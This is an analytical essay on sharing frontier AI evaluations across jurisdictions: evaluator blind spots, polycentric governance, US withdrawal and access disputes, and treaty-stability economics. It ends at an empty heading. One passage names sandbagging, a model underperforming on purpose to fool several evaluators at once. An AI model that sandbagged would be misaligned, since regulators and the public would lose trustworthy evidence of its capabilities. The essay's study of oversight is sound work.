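Suppose ten jurisdictions each require five tests of every new frontier model. A developer would have to arrange 50 tests per model, but only five if all ten jurisdictions accepted one shared set. If each test takes a specialist team two weeks, the shared set saves 90 team-weeks per model, which evaluators could use to test other models.

But testing once is risky. Suppose the model has a dangerous property, and any one evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If three evaluators work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

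0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The gain shrinks as the evaluators' methods become alike. They might use the same questions or the same faulty scoring software. Suppose that half the time they share a blind spot, so that they all find the property or all miss it, and that the rest of the time they are independent. The chance that all three miss it is then

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4%.

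Three such evaluators are only about twice as good as one. Hiring a hundred more would not bring the figure below 10%, because they would all have the same blind spot, so adding a single evaluator with a different method would help more.

The result also depends on how many passes the developer needs to release the model. If one pass out of three is enough, the developer can release it whenever at least one evaluator misses the property, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The same three evaluators can therefore make the public much safer or much less safe than one evaluator would.

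| Arrangement | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% |
| Three independent evaluators; all must pass it | 0.8% |
| Three evaluators that share a blind spot half the time; all must pass it | 10.4% |
| Three independent evaluators; one pass is enough | 48.8% |

Requiring three passes also makes a harmless model more likely to fail. If each evaluator independently flags a harmless model 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three flags it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Evaluators therefore need a way to settle disagreements, such as reading the model's answers together.

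A sensible compromise would be for three evaluators to run five tests each and for all ten jurisdictions to accept the results. This would require 15 tests instead of 50 and keep most of the protection. To prevent developers from shopping for a favorable evaluator, the evaluators would have to register each test before it starts and share failures as well as passes. Otherwise, a developer could hide two failures and report only the pass.

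The figures are invented, but both effects have appeared in practice. Three institutes in the Network found a scoring error because they had all run the same mathematics test. In the Network's ten-language exercise, by contrast, one AI model judged all the answers, so any systematic mistake could affect every language. Human reviewers caught some of its mistakes because they worked differently from it.

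Sandbagging could be a particularly bad blind spot because it may fool several evaluators in the same way. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, but inspecting the developer's training records might.

### When rules really conflict

National rules can differ without conflicting. If one country requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and another above 10²⁶, a developer can obey both by getting the first licence at the lower threshold, though this may cost money. ITU staff warn that uncoordinated national rules could raise such costs and weaken governance.

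Two rules conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. The European Commission can make a developer switch off logging while evaluators work. Suppose another country required a complete log of everyone who used the model's weights. The developer could not obey both rules during a European evaluation unless one authority made an exception. A second evaluator would not help, because there is no mistake for another test to find.

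Most differences in AI rules so far seem to be of the milder kind, such as the differing terms that worried participants in the meeting Tanner and colleagues describe. These differences have almost no benefit. If "serious help" means one thing in London and another in Brussels, evaluators cannot easily compare their findings and lose the chance to catch each other's errors. Having several evaluators is therefore more useful when they share definitions.

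CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that companies able to navigate incompatible rules will shape AI's future. That may be good advice for companies, but it does little to help a government that needs to know whether a model is safe. The article is also mainly about how people adopt AI, where countries have better reasons to differ. Each country can set rules for AI that suit its own schools, for example, but a pathogen made with AI's help would spread across borders whatever the local rules were.

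### The case for many centres

Supporters of having many authorities often call the arrangement *polycentric*, meaning that the authorities overlap and work at different levels, such as a city, a country and an international body. *Fragmented* can describe the same institutions, but it sounds like a criticism.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom made the idea of polycentric governance well known through her studies of how people share water and fisheries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on her work to argue that a network of public and private bodies may suit a subject that changes as fast as AI better than a hierarchy. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that polycentric governance lets different places try different rules and find out sooner what works, and that anyone who wants to control the system has to win over more than one authority. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026)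 adds that if one authority fails, others may still be working.

The comparison with fisheries is weaker when it comes to checking compliance. People who fish the same waters can often see what their neighbours are doing, and they expect to meet them again. A government cannot see inside a foreign data centre. Polycentric governance of AI would need much better verification before governments could rely on each other the way fishing villages do.

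*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues on more practical grounds that a worldwide agreement with uniform standards and binding enforcement is unrealistic for now, because rival states have reasons to hide what their AI can do. It proposes that governments can start at home, or with arrangements like the one between the United States and Britain, and extend them later. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), like Wyckoff, would strengthen the existing institutions and the links between them.

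Starting small is probably right, but the White House's request to keep new models from UK AISI shows how fragile a small arrangement can be. A polycentric system is resilient only if another centre can do the work when one drops out. If all the evaluators depend on the same few American companies for access to models, they can all lose that access at the same time.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises a different objection. It accepts that the theory of regime complexes fits commercial AI, where standards bodies, regulators and companies overlap, but says the theory does not fit military and other strategic programmes, because they belong to rival blocs that share very little. If so, adding more forums would not help anyone check the most secret systems. The objection is persuasive for a purely military programme, but less so for frontier models in general, because armed forces want to use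 the same models as everyone else. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense quarrelled publicly over whether the military could use Claude for lethal decisions or domestic mass surveillance.

### Maas and the missing companies

*Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, argues that institutions have to cope with three kinds of change: in how people use AI, in international law as AI alters it, and in the politics of the regime complex itself. A design that ignores these changes may soon be out of date. Maas therefore offers tools for choosing and adapting institutions rather than a single blueprint.

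According to Chesterman's review of the book, Maas is sceptical of banning particular AI techniques because most have both harmless and harmful uses. He prefers to focus on what a system can do. This focus fits the experience with compute thresholds, which become less meaningful as training becomes more efficient, but it makes governments more dependent on good evaluations.

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks Maas's book says too little about power, especially about private companies. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but Chesterman objects that a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. They also control much of the computing power and expertise that a regulator would need. Maas discusses companies mostly as participants in institutions that states run.

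This criticism weakens both sides of the argument about centralisation. One world agency and ten national institutes would have the same problem if the developer could refuse them access. Chesterman thinks states still have some power, and gives American controls on chip exports as an example. But he notes that such power can change with an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that included controls on the weights of some advanced models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

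The criticism does give governments one reason to act together. Suppose ten countries each account for 4% of a developer's sales. If one country threatens on its own to close its market, 4% is at risk, and the developer might accept the loss. If all ten make the same threat, 40% is at risk. They would need to agree in advance on what would trigger the threat, but they could do that without a world agency.

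*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap between the people who check AI systems and anyone with the authority to stop one. Companies build the systems, evaluators can examine them and issue warnings, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Adding evaluators improves the warnings but doesn't give anyone the authority to act on them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at 50 older mechanisms of control, such as referees and automatic halts on stock exchanges. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This supports the advice to start small, although a list of mechanisms that people still remember cannot show how many small starts failed. Chesterman is more pessimistic and thinks major new international institutions require a crisis. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face prompted a UN brief and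 several declarations, but no new institution with power over developers.

### Which jobs to share and which to duplicate

*The Digital Gorilla* suggests coordinating on catastrophic risks and basic rights while letting societies experiment with the rest. This is a reasonable starting point but doesn't go far enough for frontier AI, because governments need both coordination and varied approaches to the same catastrophic risk.

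Definitions and report formats should be as uniform as possible. Having many definitions of uplift makes results harder to compare without making anyone safer. Patterns in incident reports are also easier to see when the reports are collected in one place. One body could set the definitions and formats and collect the reports without having any power over developers, which should make it easier for states to accept.

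Designing and running the tests should instead fall to a few evaluators who work separately, with different methods and preferably different funders. Three or four good ones would probably be enough, since each additional evaluator finds less than the one before. Countries without an institute could rely on these evaluators' results, as long as they could see the failures too.

The authority to stop a release is the hardest to assign. A central body could block a model in every market, but if it made a bad decision or came under a company's influence, every country would suffer. Leaving the decision to each jurisdiction avoids that danger, but a developer whose model is rejected in one country could still sell it in another. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that each would review a model whenever any recognised evaluator documents a failure. Each would still make its own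 decision, but they would need a common definition of failure.

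## How far has the United States withdrawn?

A few trusted institutes can share the work of testing frontier models only if they have access to them, and American companies develop most of the leading models. In 2025 and 2026 the US government left dozens of international organisations, but hardly any of them wrote rules for AI. It usually remained a member of the bodies involved in AI governance but did less in them. It refused to sign statements, stopped publishing test results and, for a few weeks, asked its companies to keep new models from a close ally. It also agreed voluntary safety measures with its own developers and opened talks with China.

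The table sorts the main steps into formal exit, non-participation, and denial of access or data. One vote fits none of these.

| Date | What the US government did | Kind of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Declined to sign the Paris summit statement | Non-participation |
| July 2025 | Announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026 | Formal exit |
| January 2026 | Announced that it would leave 66 international organisations | Formal exit, or an end to funding and participation |
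| February 2026 | Voted against appointing the UN scientific panel's members | None; it opposed the Panel from inside the UN |
| February 2026 | Reportedly declined to back the International AI Safety Report | Non-participation |
| June 2026 | Put export controls on Anthropic's newest models for about two weeks | Denial of access |
| June 2026 | Told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations | Denial of data |
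| September 2026 | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI, then reversed this by 11 October | Denial of access |

### The formal exits

On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave 66 organisations, most of them backed by the UN. It called them "wasteful, ineffective, or harmful", according to Semafor's *US withdraws from key UN climate treaty and 65 other groups* (2026). The president's order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows, since a state cannot resign from a UN department while it belongs to the UN.

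None of the 66 organizations on the withdrawal list sets technical standards for AI. The ITU and the OECD are not on the list, and ISO could not have been, because ANSI, a private nonprofit, holds the American seat there.

Some of the 66 organisations do work related to AI. FedScoop's *Trump administration withdraws U.S. from global open government initiative* notes that several dealt with cybersecurity. One, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, helps countries strengthen their cyber defences, which matters more as AI models get better at hacking. The list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the climate counterpart of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

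The formal US withdrawal most relevant to AI standards is from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave the agency at the end of December 2026. The recommendation is not binding and does not specify how to test a frontier model, so the exit will have little effect on verification.

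### Votes and declarations

The United States has changed its position at the UN more than its membership. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus, and in August 2025 it let the Assembly create the scientific panel by consensus. But in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members, and its diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The vote did not stop the panel's work or prevent American scientists from serving on it.

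Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit the same month. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to the White House text of his speech (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. The Dialogue first met in Geneva that July, so he was objecting to the idea of the forum rather than to anything governments had done there.

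The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, but a year later it joined dozens of other governments in endorsing the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, points out that the declaration stresses voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation, much as the Trump administration does. American officials will evidently sign an international text on AI if it contains no commitments they dislike.

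The refusal in Paris is also weak evidence of withdrawal because Britain refused too and still went on to coordinate the Network. The US response to the second International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, may be better evidence. The United States declined to back the report, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* in the critical newsletter equitablefutures. The report is not binding, so if the newsletter is right, the administration was unwilling to endorse even a summary of the evidence.

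### The export controls of June 2026

In mid-June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because it was worried about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Axios. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had checked its safeguards and found them extremely robust.

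The controls barred foreign users from both models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this use of export controls unprecedented and says it forced the models out of public access. American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may be why Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users abroad.

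The loss of access lasted only two weeks, but it showed governments and companies outside the United States that they could lose an American model overnight. Kratsios had recently given partner countries the opposite message in New Delhi, where he promised them AI infrastructure that would belong to them and praised President Trump for repealing a rule that put countries such as India in a second tier for AI exports. A country that had bought an American data centre to run Mythos 5 would have kept the data centre but lost access to the model.

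### The dispute over British testing

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations, with weaker safeguards than its public models. UK AISI did not get to test it before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this had never happened with an Anthropic model, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

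UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had therefore not singled out Britain. In an announcement quoted by the Greek news site Enikos, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

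Politico revealed the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic in late September. News organisations described it in three different ways.

| Account | What the White House asked | When UK AISI could start testing |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, relayed by Mint | Wait until the US government has tested the model | After the American tests |
| Bloomberg, carried by NDTV Profit | Wait until US authorities consider the model secure | After American approval |
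| The Telegraph, relayed by Reuters (Rozen) | Don't share the model before release | After release |

The differences between these accounts affect how much time an evaluator has to test a model. If a developer finished a model 40 days before release and American officials took 25 days to test it, UK AISI would get the last 15 days under Politico's account. Under Bloomberg's, it would get 15 days if the Americans were satisfied and possibly none if they were not. Under the Telegraph's, it would get no time and could not influence the release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* goes further and calls the request a ban.

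Politico's account has the best direct evidence because it quotes a senior American official. He said the White House wanted to review each model and make sure American systems were secure before partners received the model. His reason was that "they're American companies", and he said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy would delay partners' access rather than ban it.

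His explanation doesn't fit all the facts. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either American officials had finished with Astra by then, or the policy was newer or less strict than he said. UK AISI also still did not have Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks after Anthropic released it to American organisations, which is worse than a short wait before release. LBC attributes this to the White House's request, while Bloomberg says that Anthropic never gave the institute a reason.

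The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Spokespeople for President Trump and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the public evidence for the reversal comes mainly from British sources.

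When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan was confident that UK AISI could test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### CAISI's year

Foreign governments that want to learn from American tests depend on CAISI, which had a difficult 2026. Its role had already changed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name. Lutnick said governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The renamed centre would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resist what the administration considered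 overregulation abroad.

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In early November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, was filling in.

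In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to halt its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside the government. The White House also had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

The Wall Street Journal's sources describe this partly as a struggle over who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted national security to count for more. Other officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI, while advisers such as the investor David Sacks worried that too much testing by anyone would slow companies down. Some of those who pushed CAISI aside wanted the government to take the models' dangers more seriously,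 so the halt was not simply a victory for people who oppose safety tests.

Foreign institutes still lost the benefit of a civilian unit that could publish its findings and discuss them with researchers. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this openness was unlikely to continue if security agencies took over. If the United States finds that a model can break into hospital computers but keeps the result secret, British hospitals will not know to prepare.

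Some public measurement continued. In July NIST launched a programme that grades models on data their developers have not seen, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Scale AI also published the results of DualChem, the chemistry test it built with CAISI. Both show how well models perform on particular tests, which is less useful to a foreign regulator than a report on whether one named model is dangerous.

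By October the centre had been renamed CAISSI, after President Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics or the technology industry could now influence the centre's findings. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money, according to La Nación's report of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. More money would help, because the centre's budget is much smaller than UK AISI's.

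### The government's reasons

American officials have defended these decisions by citing sovereignty, innovation, competition with China and the security of the models. These reasons justify some of the decisions better than others.

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance has to be local because countries have different needs. In his view, international efforts either are symbolic or take away a country's right to decide for itself. He offered American technology instead, which countries could run under their own laws. His argument is strong against a world agency that could overrule governments, but much weaker against the UN's scientific panel, which can't tell anyone what to do, or the Network, whose members choose their own tests. It also doesn't explain the request about UK AISI, since Britain was not asking the United States to accept any rule.

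The case for innovation is that rules would slow an industry the United States leads. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes that lead partly to the government's refusal to burden companies with regulation. The order also rules out compulsory licences or approval before release, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Kratsios said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out poorer countries. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world neglected for decades out of fear.

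This argument has some merit, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones. But it applies to binding rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act. The Paris statement was not binding, so no company would have lost a licence or been fined under it.

President Trump has said that the United States cannot let China take the lead. That is a reason to avoid limits that China might secretly break, especially while nobody can reliably verify a limit on computation in data centres. But it gives the United States little reason to do less testing with Britain and Japan, whose institutes could help to find flaws in Chinese models. The administration has also agreed to a dialogue with China on AI, so it does not treat the rivalry as a reason to avoid all contact.

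Security is the best reason for the export controls and the British request. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help an attacker or a defender, and the US government wants to repair American systems before more people have the model. But British systems have weaknesses too. Narayan said two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. While the Americans repair their own systems first, British systems stay exposed to anyone who steals the model or builds a similar one. Security is therefore a better argument for a short delay, with warnings to allies, than for keeping the model from them altogether.

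### Signs of engagement

The United States is still a member of the Network, and Bessent attended the Paris meeting on AI security in November 2026. In New Delhi, Kratsios also announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards. American officials have little objection to common technical methods as long as companies and governments can decide whether to use them.

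The clearest change in domestic policy was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative American outlet, quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

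1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

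Only the outside auditor provides verification, because the other three layers belong to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The reports go to the company's own board, and the four layers include no provision for sending them to the US government or a foreign one. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the company has to report to a regulator.

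Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a further promise to set a timetable by the end of December for technical controls on what the models do.

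Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The standards are also internal, so six auditors could apply six different sets. Even so, the promises have dates, which makes them easier to check than general ones, and by February it should be clear whether the companies have kept them. The accord says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, a surprising concession from a government so opposed to regulation.

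A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may take this further. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says it has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including standards and how companies report breaches. Its deadline is therefore around the beginning of February 2027. On 9 October, the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters. If companies comply, the government will have more information about incidents to share with other countries, including through the planned incident channel with China.

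### Is "withdrawal" the right word?

The United States has left UNESCO, but no other body that matters much to AI standards or model testing, so "withdrawn" is misleading if it suggests a wider exit. The word is more accurate for the Network's joint tests, where the American role shrank. It is also fair for the UN, where the United States sponsored a resolution on AI but later voted against the scientists who would study it.

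"Withdrawal" fits the access dispute less well. The administration still wanted to test frontier models, but it wanted to test them first and to decide who else could see them and the results. "Control" describes that better, although the effect on an institute waiting for a model may be the same.

The US record as a whole can reasonably be called a "partial withdrawal", but that term doesn't convey how quickly American policy can change. UNESCO had 17 months' notice of the US withdrawal. UK AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 without an explanation from Anthropic, and Narayan attributed the promise of future access to conversations with the Americans.

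## What happens to coordination when a leading state leaves?

American policy on AI changes so quickly that nobody can say whether the United States will still belong to the Network in two years, or whether its companies will still work with foreign evaluators. No leading state has fully left an AI arrangement yet, so the best guides to what would happen are economic theory and earlier exits from other arrangements, such as climate treaties and an association of countries that mine aluminium ore.

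### What the others would lose

The other countries could lose up to five things, and some are much easier to replace than others.

Legal power over developers is the hardest contribution to replace. Only American authorities can order OpenAI to admit inspectors to its offices in San Francisco. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but its strongest threat is to close the European market. No international AI body can use American legal powers today, so an American departure would not reduce the Network's legal reach, but it would greatly reduce that of a future inspectorate.

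Access to models depends on developers as well as their government. A company could keep working with UK AISI after the United States left the Network. It could also stop while the United States was still a member, as happened for a few weeks in 2026.

Losing a leading state's funding would affect the Network least, because each institute covers its own costs. It would affect a UN agency with inspectors much more, since the richest members usually pay the largest share.

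American expertise is probably easier to replace. The Network has already run joint tests with little or no American help, and UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI.

The last loss is the leading state's example to others. If the United States leaves, Japan or Canada may question whether to stay. This loss is the hardest to measure, and economists have studied it most.

### Why countries stay in an agreement

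No court or police force can make a country stay in a treaty, so the treaty has to be worth staying in. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries such an agreement can hold. The core condition has two parts. For an agreement with *k* members:

- no member gains by leaving, so a member among *k* does at least as well as an outsider would if *k* − 1 remained;
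- no outsider gains by joining, so an outsider facing *k* members does at least as well as it would as member *k* + 1.

FAO, the UN's food agency, gives an example based on Barrett's model. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each benefits from every country's cuts but pays only for its own. The countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each of the others chooses what is best for itself.

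| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The agreement stops growing at three members. A member that left the other two would get 4,600, no more than it gets by staying. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but already gets 6,200 outside. The three members achieve only about 12% of the gain possible with all ten. Even if all ten signed, any one could leave and get 32,600 instead of 20,000, so the full agreement would not last.

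The other members' response to an exit deters each member from leaving. When one leaves, the rest cut less, which hurts the leaver. In a large agreement, each exit makes little difference to the others, so they adjust their cuts only slightly and the leaver loses little. They could threaten to stop cutting altogether, but doing so would hurt them too, and they would be tempted to forgive the leaver and start again. If everyone expects them to back down, the threat won't deter anyone. Britain and Japan would have the same difficulty if they threatened to stop testing American models, because they need those tests themselves.

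The number three is specific to this example. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that on some problems even three countries are too many for full cooperation, while on others 200 can manage it. But nearly every country will cooperate fully only when the total gain is small. It also finds that the main difficulty is getting countries to take part, because a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating. FAO concludes that treaties with very many signatories are unlikely to require much more than states would do anyway. AI governance fits this pattern so far. Nearly 170 states attended the UN's Global Dialogue, which gave them no new obligations.

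These models are simple, and their results depend on what they assume about costs. Economists have since found assumptions under which much larger agreements hold together. The ten countries are also identical, which is a poor description of AI, where one or two countries matter far more than the rest.

### An example with a leader

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member of a testing arrangement pays 3 a year to take part and gains 10 times the share of frontier models the arrangement covers. A member then breaks even when the arrangement covers 30% of frontier models.

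| Situation | Share covered | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader inside | 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Leader outside | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Leader outside, checks at the point of sale | 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

When the leader leaves and takes its developers with it, each remaining member loses 1 a year and would save money by leaving too. If a departing member has its own developer, coverage falls further and the others have even less reason to stay. The arrangement collapses even though the members value testing as much as they did before.

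In the last row, the members check every model that a company wants to sell in their markets, wherever the company is based, much as the EU does. The members miss models that developers use only internally or never offer in those markets, but they still cover 60% and gain 3 each.

A positive gain may not be enough to keep a member, because the country might do even better outside. Take a country with no frontier developers. If it leaves, coverage stays at 0.6, and if the members publish everything they learn, it gets the full benefit of 6 without paying. To stay, it needs some benefit that only members get. If *s* is the share of the benefit that also reaches outsiders, the country stays when

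10 × 0.6 − 3 ≥ 10 × 0.6 × *s*, which means *s* ≤ 0.5.

By the same calculation, with the leader inside and coverage at 0.9, the members could give away up to two-thirds of the benefit (*s* = 2/3), but only half after the leader left. They might then publish their methods but keep early warnings and sensitive results for themselves. This would help hold the group together, but countries that cannot afford to join would learn less.

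### When states leave international organisations

Most international organisations have survived when member states left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, used mainly news reports to count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. A country is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when its relative power is declining and it expects to have less bargaining power later.

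Many governments threaten to leave international organizations because they want changes. About 90% of threats don't lead to withdrawal. In 2018, for example, President Trump said the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, but it stayed after obtaining lower costs. About half of the countries that leave later rejoin. The United States has left UNESCO and returned twice, most recently in 2023, partly because it didn't want China to gain influence there in its absence.

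In the coverage example, whether the members should stay depends partly on the chance that the leader returns. If they expected it back in four years, they would lose 4 each by staying until then. Staying would still make sense if they would have to spend more than that to rebuild the arrangement from nothing.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, tested whether exits kill organisations. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, closed its headquarters or went ten years without a full meeting. They then used a survival model, which estimates how the risk of death in a given year changes after an exit, allowing for such things as the organisation's size, region and purpose.

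An organisation's risk of dying rose measurably after a founding member left, but not after exits in general or after several members left at once. The coefficient in the main model implies that an organisation that had just lost a founder was about five times as likely to die in the following year as a similar one that had not. This estimate is very imprecise, and the data fit anything from about 1.4 to 20 times. Some founders may also have left because the organisation was already failing, as with the Warsaw Pact at the end of the Cold War.

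Surprisingly, organisations that lost an economically powerful member seemed to do better than others, and only five of the 51 died. The study suggests that the remaining members carried out reforms, became more united or won the powerful state back. But the coefficient is so extreme that it puts the risk of death at practically zero, probably because no organisation in the data died in the year right after such an exit. It is therefore weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps. "Powerful" is also relative to the other members, so these cases include South Africa's exit from the UN's food agency as well as American exits.

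The closest parallel to AI is the International Bauxite Association, one of the five organisations that collapsed. Australia, which produced about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced in 1991 that it would leave. Other important members also left, money ran short, and the association was gone by 1997. An organisation that exists to influence a market has little to offer once a large producer is outside it. AI testing is similar because its value depends on how many of the important models it covers.

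An institution can also survive a member's departure but become less able to do its job. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that this left a smaller, more united group of anti-whaling countries. But Japan was then free to resume commercial whaling, the activity the commission existed to regulate. The Network could likewise become more harmonious without the United States while the most capable models moved out of its reach.

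These findings cover formal organisations with a treaty and a secretariat. The Network and the Paris Call have neither, so they may be more fragile. Most treaty organisations also make a departing state wait six months to a year, which gives the others time to negotiate or find money, whereas a developer can cut off an evaluator's access in a day.

### A simulation of the American exit from the Paris agreement

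Many economic models of climate cooperation predict that when one country does more, others will do less. But people often contribute more when they see others contributing. In 2020 Sælen, Hovi and colleagues built a simulation in which countries also contribute more when others do (*How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*).

The simulation has 162 actors, counting the EU as one. Every five years, each actor makes a new pledge to cut emissions, based on its original willingness plus a response to what the others have promised and delivered. A *reciprocity* setting controls the strength of that response. At 0.5, an actor raises its own effort by half a percentage point when the others' effort rises by one point. Actors also trust each other's promises more after an international review confirms earlier cuts.

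Nobody knows the true values of these settings, so Sælen and colleagues ran the model with more than a million combinations. They compared three cases: the United States never leaves, leaves for one presidential term and delays its cuts by four years, or leaves for two terms and delays them by ten.

| American exit | Runs that stay within the 2 °C emissions budget |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64% |
| One term | 0.33% |
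| Two terms | 0.12% |

These results assume that countries never weaken a pledge. Because the settings in most runs may be unrealistic, the results are more useful for comparing rows and are not forecasts. A one-term exit by the United States reduced the number of successful runs by about half, and a two-term exit reduced it by about four-fifths, even though the United States always came back.

Most of the long-term damage from the American exit came from other countries' emissions. In one of the more hopeful scenarios, the exit affected American emissions immediately, but from around 2040 it affected other countries' emissions more. Because countries reciprocated, each one's effort had encouraged the others, and after the exit weaker effort spread in the same way. When countries in the model did not respond to each other, the exit did little harm beyond American emissions, but the 2 °C goal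 was out of reach with or without it.

If Britain, Japan and Canada test AI models mainly because the United States does, coordination on testing may grow quickly while the United States takes part and shrink for years after it leaves. A U.S. exit would do less damage if each country had its own reasons to test.

According to Sælen and colleagues, a related simulation, *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, found that smaller groups of willing countries suffered significantly without American leadership, but that it mattered less whether the United States might join later or stayed out for good. For the Network, this would mean that some of the harm came when the United States stopped helping to lead the joint tests, well before any formal exit.

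### Kyoto and Paris

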